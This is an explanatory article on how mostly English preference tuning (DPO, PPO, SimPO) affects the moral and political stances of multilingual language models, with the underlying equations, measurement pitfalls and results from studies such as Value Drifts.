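# Cross-lingual transfer of preference tuning to moral and value stances

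## Preference tuning and the value stances of multilingual models

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. A chat assistant is such a model after further training. People who use assistants in many languages ask them moral and political questions, such as whether the state should execute murderers, admit more immigrants or allow abortion. A model's value stance is the position it takes on such a question, whether support, opposition or neutrality. Stances depend partly on preference tuning, a late stage of training in which developers adjust the model to favour answers that judges preferred. Most of the answers judged are in English.

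Cross-lingual transfer means that training a model in one language changes what it does in another. Developers usually welcome it because they don't have to teach each skill separately in every language. It is less clear whether transfer is desirable for moral and political stances, or whether it happens to the same degree in every language. Researchers have studied the question mostly on open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which anyone can download and retrain. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial systems, so these findings may or may not apply to them.

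### From raw text to a chat assistant

Apertus, a family of open models from a group of Swiss universities, is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about it. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe three stages that most current models share in some form.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, in this case over 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data outside English. The developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model can continue a newspaper article in Romanian but does not reliably answer a question. Its training also shapes it with the opinions expressed in the text, along with the grammar.

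Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of the answer paired with each prompt. The Apertus SFT collection holds roughly four million examples, more than half of them in its multilingual and regional-language categories.

Preference tuning, the third stage, trains a model on candidate answers to the same prompt, with judgments of which are better. These judgments may come from a person, but often come from another model. For about 380,000 ordinary prompts, the Apertus team scored answers with an existing reward model, which is a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer a number. For about 73,000 politically or morally controversial prompts, they had a language model grade each answer against a written charter of principles. They then tuned Apertus with QRPO, which learns from absolute scores, whereas the more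 common methods learn from pairs.

### Why the preference data are mostly English

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of the human comparisons Meta collected for its Llama 3 models were general English and 5% were multilingual. The rest covered coding, reasoning and tool use. Public data are also mostly English. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By January 2024 its users had written in more than 100 languages, but 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2% (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Both sets of figures are now old and may not describe the models of 2026.

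Preference data is scarce outside English partly because it is expensive to collect. Crawlers can gather existing text for pretraining, but a preference judgment needs someone who reads the language to compare two answers carefully. *CM-Align* (2025), a paper on building multilingual preference pairs, names two obstacles, expensive annotation and the errors that come from translating English pairs to save money. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, suppose that companies hold large amounts of multilingual data but note that smaller developers and academics generally cannot get it. Their project, a comparison site run by the French government, shows that preference data can be collected at scale in another language. It had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its data are in French. But a developer who uses a standard open preference dataset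 will still usually get an English one.

### From a comparison to a training signal

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of paired answers for *Value Drifts*, a study of how training changes a model's stances. For the prompt "How do you think we should handle violent criminals?", one answer calls the death penalty just and necessary, while the other rejects it as irreversible and argues for secure prisons and rehabilitation. They labelled the data once with the supporting answers as preferred and once with the opposing ones, so the second version prefers the answer against the death penalty.

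Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z), \qquad z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

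The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

This assumption causes a problem for questions of value. If 60% of annotators prefer the answer against the death penalty and 40% prefer the other answer, the formula fits a single score difference of about 0.4 in favor of the first. This represents the annotators as all sharing a mild preference and omits the disagreement between the two groups.

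Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers estimate them. They take a model, typically the one that came out of SFT, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and fit its parameters $\phi$ to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. The loss shrinks as the reward model $r_\phi$ scores preferred answers further above rejected ones.

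The next step uses those scores to train the language model itself. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference tuning, normally the SFT model. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the goal is

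$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's current answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the model closer to the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that score well, because a reward model is only accurate for answers like those it was trained on. It could also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

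Developers long pursued this goal with reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the parameters. That works but is costly and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalised goal has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward through the model that maximises it:

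$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. Luckily it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $m(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at answer $y$. Putting what is left of the reward, $\beta\,m(y)$, into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

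$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(m(y_w) - m(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The tuned language model also serves as its own reward model. The implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before tuning.

### One pair about the death penalty

To illustrate the loss on the pair above with invented numbers, suppose the SFT model gives the answer against the death penalty a log-probability of −120 and the answer in favour −110. (Logarithms are convenient here because any whole paragraph is very improbable.) The answer in favour is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under the SFT model. This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO.

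At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. The factor of 22,000 does not affect the DPO loss, which depends only on how far the model has moved from its starting point. The update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the implicit rewards rank the pair. Here the rewards are tied, so the weight is $0.5\beta$.

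Suppose that after many steps the two log-probabilities are −112 and −122, so the preferred answer has gained 8 and the rejected one has lost 12. The bracket is now 0.1 × (8 + 12) = 2, which gives an implied probability of 88% that the preferred answer wins and a loss of 0.13. The weight has fallen to 0.12, so further updates from this pair will be small. The ranking has also flipped, and the answer against the death penalty is now more likely than the other by the same factor of 22,000.

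With $\beta$ at 0.5, a total movement of only 4 instead of 20 would give the same loss. The pro-death-penalty answer would then still be about 400 times more likely than the competing answer.

The update acts on every difference between the preferred and rejected answers, including tone and length, so a dataset moves stances only if those answers differ in the values they express. The loss is computed entirely from English text, but the update changes the same parameters that produce the model's French and Hindi answers. Any change in those answers is therefore a side effect, which can only be determined by measuring it.

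### Measuring a value stance

A value stance needs a question that calls for judgment. "What is the current immigration rate?" does not qualify; "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" does. Both examples come from Bhatia and colleagues, who define a model's value on a topic $T$ as three averages, one for each possible stance:

$$v_s(T) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q} \bar{p}_s(x)$$

Here $s$ is one of the stances support, neutral and oppose, and $Q$ is a set of $|Q|$ questions on the topic. The model answers each question $x$ freely, and $\bar{p}_s(x)$ is the average probability that its answer takes stance $s$ on the topic. To estimate this probability, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o, a commercial model, classified each answer, and the researchers averaged the probability it gave each label over the five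 answers. For example, an answer about violent criminals that argues for rehabilitation instead of execution would count as opposing the death penalty. The label describes the stance on the topic, whatever the wording of the question, so "Yes, stop all immigration" counts as opposing immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 classified answers by hand and agreed with 92% of the labels. A second commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

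The cheaper method is to show the model a statement and ask whether it agrees. "The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes" is one, from the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used 239 statements that Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Beyond prompt brittleness* from voting advice applications, the websites that match European voters to parties. Such statements suit comparisons between languages because they exist in several, either in the original or in translation. Weeber and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each wording of a statement and scored them as

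$$\text{score} = \frac{n_f - n_a}{n}$$

where $n_f$ counts the replies in favour of a policy, $n_a$ those against, and $n$ all of them. If a model disagreed with the death-penalty statement 24 times and agreed 6 times, its score on the death penalty would be −0.6. They repeated this over 72 wordings of each statement, including paraphrases, negations and reversed answer options. Nine of their fifteen models failed more than half of the resulting consistency tests, and they left those nine out of the comparison between languages.

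Forced-choice questions can misstate what a model would write on its own. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now old, agreed with about a third of 62 propositions in multiple choice but disagreed with the same ones in free text. Newer work points the same way. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, got different results from different prompting and sampling methods. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' value rankings on a questionnaire with the rankings implied by their answers to everyday queries. These correlated at only about 0.3, while the rankings from two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74.

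### Two opposed worries

If English tuning does move stances in every language, the people who judged English answers have set the moral defaults for users in Jakarta and Warsaw, who were not consulted. Weeber and colleagues repeat a conjecture from earlier work that tuned models may lean left because the people who write instruction data tend to be young, well educated and liberal. There is firmer evidence that models are more uniform than their users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found more variation in their preferences than in the responses of 21 models, though this does not show that English data caused the uniformity. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the team behind Apertus, argue that off-the-shelf preference data and reward models generally ignore the values of any particular population,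 so they based their charter on Swiss constitutional principles and surveyed Swiss residents about it.

The opposite worry is that preference tuning in English has little or no effect in other languages. A model might then give a careful, balanced answer about the death penalty in English but, in another language, give whatever answer its pretraining text made likely. Nobody would have chosen that second answer, and a developer who tests only in English would never see it. Termignon and colleagues link the dominance of English in training data to weaker cultural alignment and safety in other languages. They present this link as motivation for their project and do not test it, so it supports the worry only indirectly.

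A multilingual model can share stances between some languages and have separate stances in others, for example if its English stances carry over to French but not to Hindi. Examining a finished model will not always show which is the case for a given language. Weeber and colleagues point out that matching answers in English and German could come from one set of opinions that serves both languages, or from two separate sets that happen to coincide. To find out, researchers have to change the model's stance in English and then ask again in German.

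## What counts as transfer and what counts as a leftover difference

Cross-lingual transfer is the causal effect of tuning a model in one language on its stances in another. If a developer tunes a model on English preference pairs about the death penalty, the transfer to German is the difference between the tuned model's German stance on the death penalty and the German stance it would have had without the English pairs. The developer can measure this by comparing the tuned model with a copy saved just before tuning, since the tuning is the only difference between them.

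A model may oppose the death penalty in both English and German before tuning, but this agreement does not show that a change in one language would transfer to the other. If the model's stances in the two languages differ before tuning and still differ afterward, the remaining gap is a leftover difference.

Transfer is even when it is equally strong in every test language. This depends on the scale used to measure it, because shifts of the same number of percentage points in two languages are usually different sizes in the units that preference tuning works in.

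### One shared stance or several that coincide

Weeber and colleagues compared two hypotheses, that a model has one opinion shared across languages and that it has a separate opinion for each language. Different answers in English and German would count in favour of separate opinions. Matching answers fit both hypotheses, because separate opinions could match by chance or because developers gave the model similar post-training in several languages. Developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to rule out similar post-training.

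Weeber and colleagues therefore tuned models on English party manifestos alone, and stances in all five of their languages moved almost uniformly.

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, had already applied the same reasoning to facts. They tested base models with 7 billion parameters on facts in 13 languages, such as the birthplaces of famous people. For each language, they picked 500 facts that a model answered correctly, edited the model to give a false answer in that language, and checked whether the false answer appeared in the others. Consistent answers across languages were a poor guide to whether the languages shared a stored fact. In BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, a fact answered correctly in one language was also answered correctly in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only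 8.4% of the time. Most of the models often gave consistent answers across Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, yet edits rarely spread between those languages.

When a model takes the same moral stance in two languages without transfer between them, a likely reason is that the training text in both languages expresses that stance. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) attributes consistency between distant languages mostly to the same knowledge appearing in the training data of each, whereas similar languages with a common script do share knowledge internally. Text in almost every language condemns slavery, for example, so a model could learn to condemn it separately in each language.

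A positive result in this test is more informative than a negative one. If German stances move after English-only tuning, the change is hard to explain without some shared mechanism, but a lack of movement has several possible explanations. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that a factual edit can fail to spread in two ways. It may barely affect how the model represents the fact in the other language, or it may change that representation in a different direction from the one an edit made in that language would need. The paper covers one family of editing methods and no preference tuning. Still, an unchanged German stance could mean that the model's English and German opinions are separate, or that the English training was too weak or too narrow to reach a shared one.

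The two hypotheses also leave out a case that the mathematics of preference tuning allows: English tuning can affect a model's English and Hindi answers equally even if those answers differed at the start. Both hypotheses assume that different answers before tuning are a sign of separate opinions.

### Why even transfer preserves a difference

Preference tuning maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution:

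$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The tuned probability of an answer is its starting probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by the normalising constant $Z(x)$. Now take a question with two possible answers, $a$ (agree) and $d$ (disagree), and leave neutral answers aside. Dividing the equation for $a$ by the equation for $d$ removes $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

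$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(d\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,d)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of agreeing is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is 0 when the model agrees half the time, positive when it agrees more often and negative when less often. Tuning adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, called the push, which equals the reward difference divided by $\beta$. In the earlier death-penalty pair, the reward difference was 2 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so the push was 20.

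Suppose a researcher asks the same question in English and in Hindi. Write $\lambda$ for the log-odds and $k$ for the push in each language. Subtracting the Hindi equation from the English one gives

$$\lambda^{\text{after}}_{\text{en}} - \lambda^{\text{after}}_{\text{hi}} = \big(\lambda^{\text{before}}_{\text{en}} - \lambda^{\text{before}}_{\text{hi}}\big) + \big(k_{\text{en}} - k_{\text{hi}}\big)$$

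If the reward is the same in both languages, the pushes are equal and the last bracket is zero, so the gap in log-odds is the same after tuning as before. Weakening the penalty does not change this gap, because a smaller $\beta$ enlarges both pushes equally. A difference between the languages can therefore remain even when transfer is complete.

A stance covers many possible answers. The equations still hold for whole stances if every agreeing answer earns one reward and every disagreeing answer earns another. If rewards vary within a stance, the push depends on which answers the starting model tends to write, so it may differ between languages just because the model argues the same position differently in Hindi.

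Researchers who work in a single language call the same effect a bias. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that the starting model's leaning carries over to the tuned model even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities however weak the KL penalty is.

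This derivation may partly explain why two findings seem to conflict. Weeber and colleagues found few differences between Western languages and almost uniform transfer. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French and found larger differences. The largest was in GPT-3.5, which scored 4.8 units further right on economics in French than in English, on an axis from −10 to 10. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that uniform transfer from one tuning run does not show what differences remain after a provider's full training. The two studies also used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain some of the conflict.

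### An invented example

In an invented example, a model agrees with a statement 50% of the time in English and 20% of the time in Hindi before tuning. In log-odds, these are 0 and −1.39. English preference tuning then raises the log-odds by 2 in English, and by either the same amount or half as much in Hindi.

| Case | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Gap to English after tuning |
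|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, push of 2 | 50% | 88% | +38 | +2 | none |
| Hindi, push of 2 | 20% | 65% | +45 | +2 | 23 points, or 1.39 in log-odds |
| Hindi, push of 1 | 20% | 40% | +20 | +1 | 48 points, or 2.39 in log-odds |

With the full push, English and Hindi move by the same amount in log-odds, so the gap on that scale stays at 1.39. In percentage points, Hindi moves further than English, even though the tuning used no Hindi, and the gap shrinks from 30 to 23. Someone who looked only at the changes in points would conclude that the tuning worked better in Hindi, while someone who saw only that Hindi ends 23 points behind might conclude that transfer was weak.

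With half the push, Hindi agreement doubles from 20% to 40%, so transfer occurred, but the two languages end up further apart than they began. A widening gap therefore does not show that transfer failed.

The change would be even in percentage points if Hindi rose by 38 points to 58%, which takes a push of about 1.7. No single result here is even on both scales, because the languages start at different percentages.

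Very strong tuning hides a leftover difference without removing it. A push of 6 in log-odds in both languages would bring English to 99.8% and Hindi to 99.0%. The log-odds gap would still be 1.39, but few users would notice a difference of less than one percentage point.

Tuning adds directly to log-odds, so they are the better scale for measuring how far a training signal reached. Percentages are better for measuring what users get, since users see only the answers. Weeber and colleagues used a score from −1 to 1, which behaves like a percentage. If every reply in the example were valid, English would go from 0 to 0.76 on this score and Hindi from −0.6 to 0.3. Shifts that look uniform on this score may not be uniform in log-odds unless the languages start close together, as they mostly did in that study.

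### What English training leaves open

The derivation assumed that the reward is the same in Hindi as in English, but English preference data do not guarantee this. The DPO loss is an average over the prompts in the dataset. If all of them are English, a model could fit the data equally well with a Hindi push of 2, 0 or −1. The penalty in the original goal is also an average over those prompts, so it does not constrain the Hindi answers either.

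Transfer is how the learned reward generalises to Hindi, and the formula cannot predict it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, one can treat any model as a reward-tuned version of any other, with a reward calculated from the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers can therefore always compute a Hindi push after the fact, but they have to test whether it equals the English push.

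Existing theory gives little assurance that preference tuning will carry over to languages missing from the data. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) derives guarantees for new prompts, but only those from the same distribution as the training pairs, which excludes Hindi prompts if the dataset is in English. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO can fail to achieve its objective when the preference data cover too few of the answers a model might give, and an English dataset covers no Hindi answers. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) adds that the reward learned by DPO depends on the language model's internal features. This suggests, but does not prove, that tuning on English will shift Hindi answers in a similar way where the model represents a Hindi question much as it represents the English one.

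Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) remark in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence. When training stops early, the model may have moved closer to the optimum on some questions or in some languages than in others. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early reduces the starting model's influence but cannot eliminate it, because the target itself contains that influence, so an early stop will not reliably erase the starting gap. The equations are best treated as a reference case that shows what equal rewards would produce and helps to interpret departures from it.

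### Other causes of a change or a gap

Measured stances can change for reasons that have little to do with values, and some of these produce a convincing imitation of transfer.

A model tuned only on English may begin to answer Hindi questions in English. Researchers call this language confusion, which *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines as answering in a language other than the one the user requested, or switching partway through. Suppose that in the invented example 40% of the replies to Hindi prompts switched to English and agreed 88% of the time, while the rest still agreed 20% of the time. Measured agreement would rise from 20% to 47% even though the replies in Hindi had not changed. Researchers can check for this by measuring language consistency before and after tuning and scoring the replies in the prompt's language separately. The risk varies greatly between models. *Mechanistic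 Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found frequent switches, mostly into English, in Llama 3 8B and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had optimised for multilingual use.

Ceiling effects can hide a real push. If a model already agrees 90% of the time, a push of 2 in log-odds adds only 8.5 points, while a push of 2 in the other direction removes 35. Weeber and colleagues saw this asymmetry in their models, which already leaned left, so tuning them to the right had a much stronger visible effect than tuning them to the left. Converting to log-odds only partly solves the problem, because estimates near 0% and 100% are unreliable. With 30 sampled replies, one more agreement raises the estimated log-odds by 0.13 if the model agreed 15 times before, but by 0.73 if it agreed 28 times. If it agrees all 30 times, the estimate is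 infinite. It is safer to choose questions on which every test language starts well away from 0% and 100%, and to tune in both directions.

Invalid answers are replies that take no clear position, such as refusals. If 100 replies split evenly and 14 of the disagreeing ones turn into refusals, agreement among the valid replies rises from 50% to 58%, although no reply has switched sides. In Weeber and colleagues' experiment, the share of valid replies fell after tuning from 98.1% to 86.5% in French, but only from 99.4% to 96.3% in English. They suggest refusals, mixed answers, unexpected wording and replies in the wrong language as possible causes. Part of the drop may also come from the change of models, since the figures before tuning cover six models and those after it cover four tuned versions. Researchers can count every invalid reply first as agreement and then as disagreement, and check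 whether the conclusion holds in both cases. *AIPsychoBench* (2025), a set of psychological questionnaires for language models, compares another language with English only on items that received valid answers in both.

Poor comprehension can look like a neutral stance that resists tuning, since a model that barely understands Hindi will answer almost at random however it was trained. Negated statements help expose this problem. A model that supports the death penalty should reject the claim that the state should never execute anyone, and one that accepts both positions is probably not following the question. It may also tend to agree with whatever it is shown. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which three models endorsed opposite items on a personality questionnaire, which inflated scores by up to 1.5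 scale points. Random answers also pass some consistency tests by luck. When the answer options are reversed, a model that guesses will give the same verdict half the time. The results therefore need a random baseline, which Weeber and colleagues included.

If a test statement sounds harsher in Hindi translation than in the English original, every version of the model may agree with it less. In the simplest case, the harsher wording lowers the Hindi log-odds of agreement by the same amount before and after tuning, so its effect cancels out of the transfer but remains in full in the leftover difference. Claims about leftover differences therefore need better translations than claims about transfer do.

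Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested how much translation matters by replacing the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations. Of the 13 differences between languages that had been robust to the choice of questions, 12 kept their sign and stayed robust. Individual estimates were less stable. Six other differences became robust only with the new translations, and one difference between Spanish and French changed sign for the model Qwen-2.5. They also checked all 62 items for changes of meaning between English and Spanish and flagged ten. Dropping these did not change the sign of any robust Spanish–English difference.

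Researchers can also find faulty items statistically. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, analysed about 100 models' answers to translated mathematics and knowledge questions. They used the most stable quarter of the questions to put English and another language on a common difficulty scale, then looked for questions that still became harder or easier in translation. The instability came from particular questions rather than affecting a whole language evenly. The method should also work for value questions if researchers measure how readily models agree instead of difficulty, though opinions may really differ by language, while correct answers to arithmetic problems do not.

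### What a sound experiment needs

An experiment on the transfer of stances should meet these conditions:

- It puts the same questions to the model immediately before and after preference tuning, in every test language, with the same sampling settings and scoring. If the earlier measurement comes from the base model instead, the result mixes in the effects of SFT. Base models are also hard to measure with forced-choice questions: those that Weeber and colleagues tried did not follow the answer format.
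- The tuning data are in one language only, and the preferred and rejected answers differ clearly in the values they express but little in length and tone.
- A second copy of the model receives the same pairs with the labels reversed. If both copies become more agreeable in Hindi, the cause is something other than the stance in the data. Half the difference between their final log-odds estimates the push from the labels themselves.
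- A third copy receives the same pairs in the test language. A Hindi push of 1 from English data would be half the English effect in the invented example, but if Hindi data also produced a push of only 1, English data would be working as well as native training.
- Both the measurements and the training are repeated. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave each questionnaire four times and found that some differences between languages varied considerably from run to run, with a standard deviation of up to 1.09 units. Repeated questions show how much a finished model's answers vary, but only repeated training shows whether another run would have produced the same transfer.
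- The results include starting and final percentages for each language, along with language consistency and the share of valid replies. Readers can then convert the changes to log-odds themselves and see whether a claim of even transfer depends on the scale.

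## How far preference tuning changes values in the language it uses

If preference tuning in English doesn't change a model's English stance on the death penalty, there is no change to transfer to German. In open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary preference data usually change stances less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, but data built from opposing answers can change them a lot.

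### Tracking stances through training

The most detailed evidence comes from *Value Drifts*, in which Bhatia and colleagues trained and tested models in English. They trained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, using SFT and then preference tuning, saving copies along the way. They asked each copy their 550 questions and recorded $v_s(T)$, its average probability of taking stance $s$ on topic $T$.

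They summarise the changes with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance between the start and end of a training stage:

$$M_s(T) = v_s^{\text{end}}(T) - v_s^{\text{start}}(T)$$

A magnitude of 0.38 for the neutral stance means answers became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral. The magnitudes of the three stances sum to zero, because whatever one stance gains the others lose.

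Drift time is the fraction of a stage's training steps that pass before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means the stance was near its extreme after a tenth of the stage's steps. Drift time is informative only if the stance moved noticeably, since random fluctuations also have a highest and lowest point. For example, in one PPO run, support for the death penalty had a drift time of 1.00 but a drift magnitude of 0.00.

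SFT changed stances quickly, in directions that depended on the dataset. On immigration, Llama 3 3B became 38 points more likely to answer neutrally after SFT on the English part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The drift time was 0.09, which is roughly when the researchers saved the first copy of the model. SFT on Alpaca, a set of tasks with answers from an older OpenAI model, raised neutrality by only 1 point and support for immigration by 15 points.

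Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. But when Bhatia and colleagues classified the examples closest to their test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals rather than carefully balanced answers. GPT-3.5 tended to refuse, and the models trained on its responses learned to do the same.

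Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets most of a model's values, but some of what they attribute to SFT probably comes from pretraining. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the stances of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on eight policy issues after each stage of training. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, which differed mainly in how strongly they leaned. However, base models answer such questions inconsistently, and the study covers only English.

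The pattern may extend to much larger commercial models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model scored similarly on safety tests. These tests covered behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and cheating on coding tasks, but not moral stances. The team also warns against applying the result to other model families.

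### Why common preference datasets move stances little

Bhatia and colleagues next tuned their SFT models on two popular English datasets of about 61,000 pairs each. UltraFeedback contains answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and HH-RLHF contains answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization), which resembles DPO but doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

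They describe the resulting drift as minimal. Preference tuning on ordinary data usually moved stances less than SFT on WildChat did, but "minimal" doesn't fit every case. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for abortion by 0.05, while SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration.

The explanation they propose is a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values. They measured the gap in each pair as the distance between the stance probabilities of its two answers:

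$$g = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p_s(y_w) - p_s(y_l)\big)^2}$$

The gap between the two answers in a pair is 0 if they have the same stance probabilities, and about 1.41 if one certainly supports and the other certainly opposes. In both datasets, it was close to zero for most pairs. If both answers recommend rehabilitation for violent criminals, DPO can teach the model which one is clearer, but little about what stance to take on the death penalty.

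Preference datasets may also contain few political answers. Ceron and colleagues classified about 224,000 documents from OLMo 3's DPO data and found that only 2.3% leaned left or right.

### Training on opposed answers

To test the effect of a wide value gap, Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of opposed answers, such as the death-penalty pair described earlier. They took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger open model, write both answers to each prompt. The table shows how much the preferred stance rose under each labelling in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The bottom row averages all 11 topics.

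| Topic | PPO, support preferred | DPO, support preferred | SimPO, support preferred | PPO, oppose preferred | DPO, oppose preferred | SimPO, oppose preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
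| Racism | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Average | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

DPO could reverse a stance almost completely. Trained on the same pairs about abortion, the same model ended up 84 points more supportive or 90 points more opposed, depending only on how the pairs were labeled. The small drift on ordinary data was therefore not an inherent limit of DPO.

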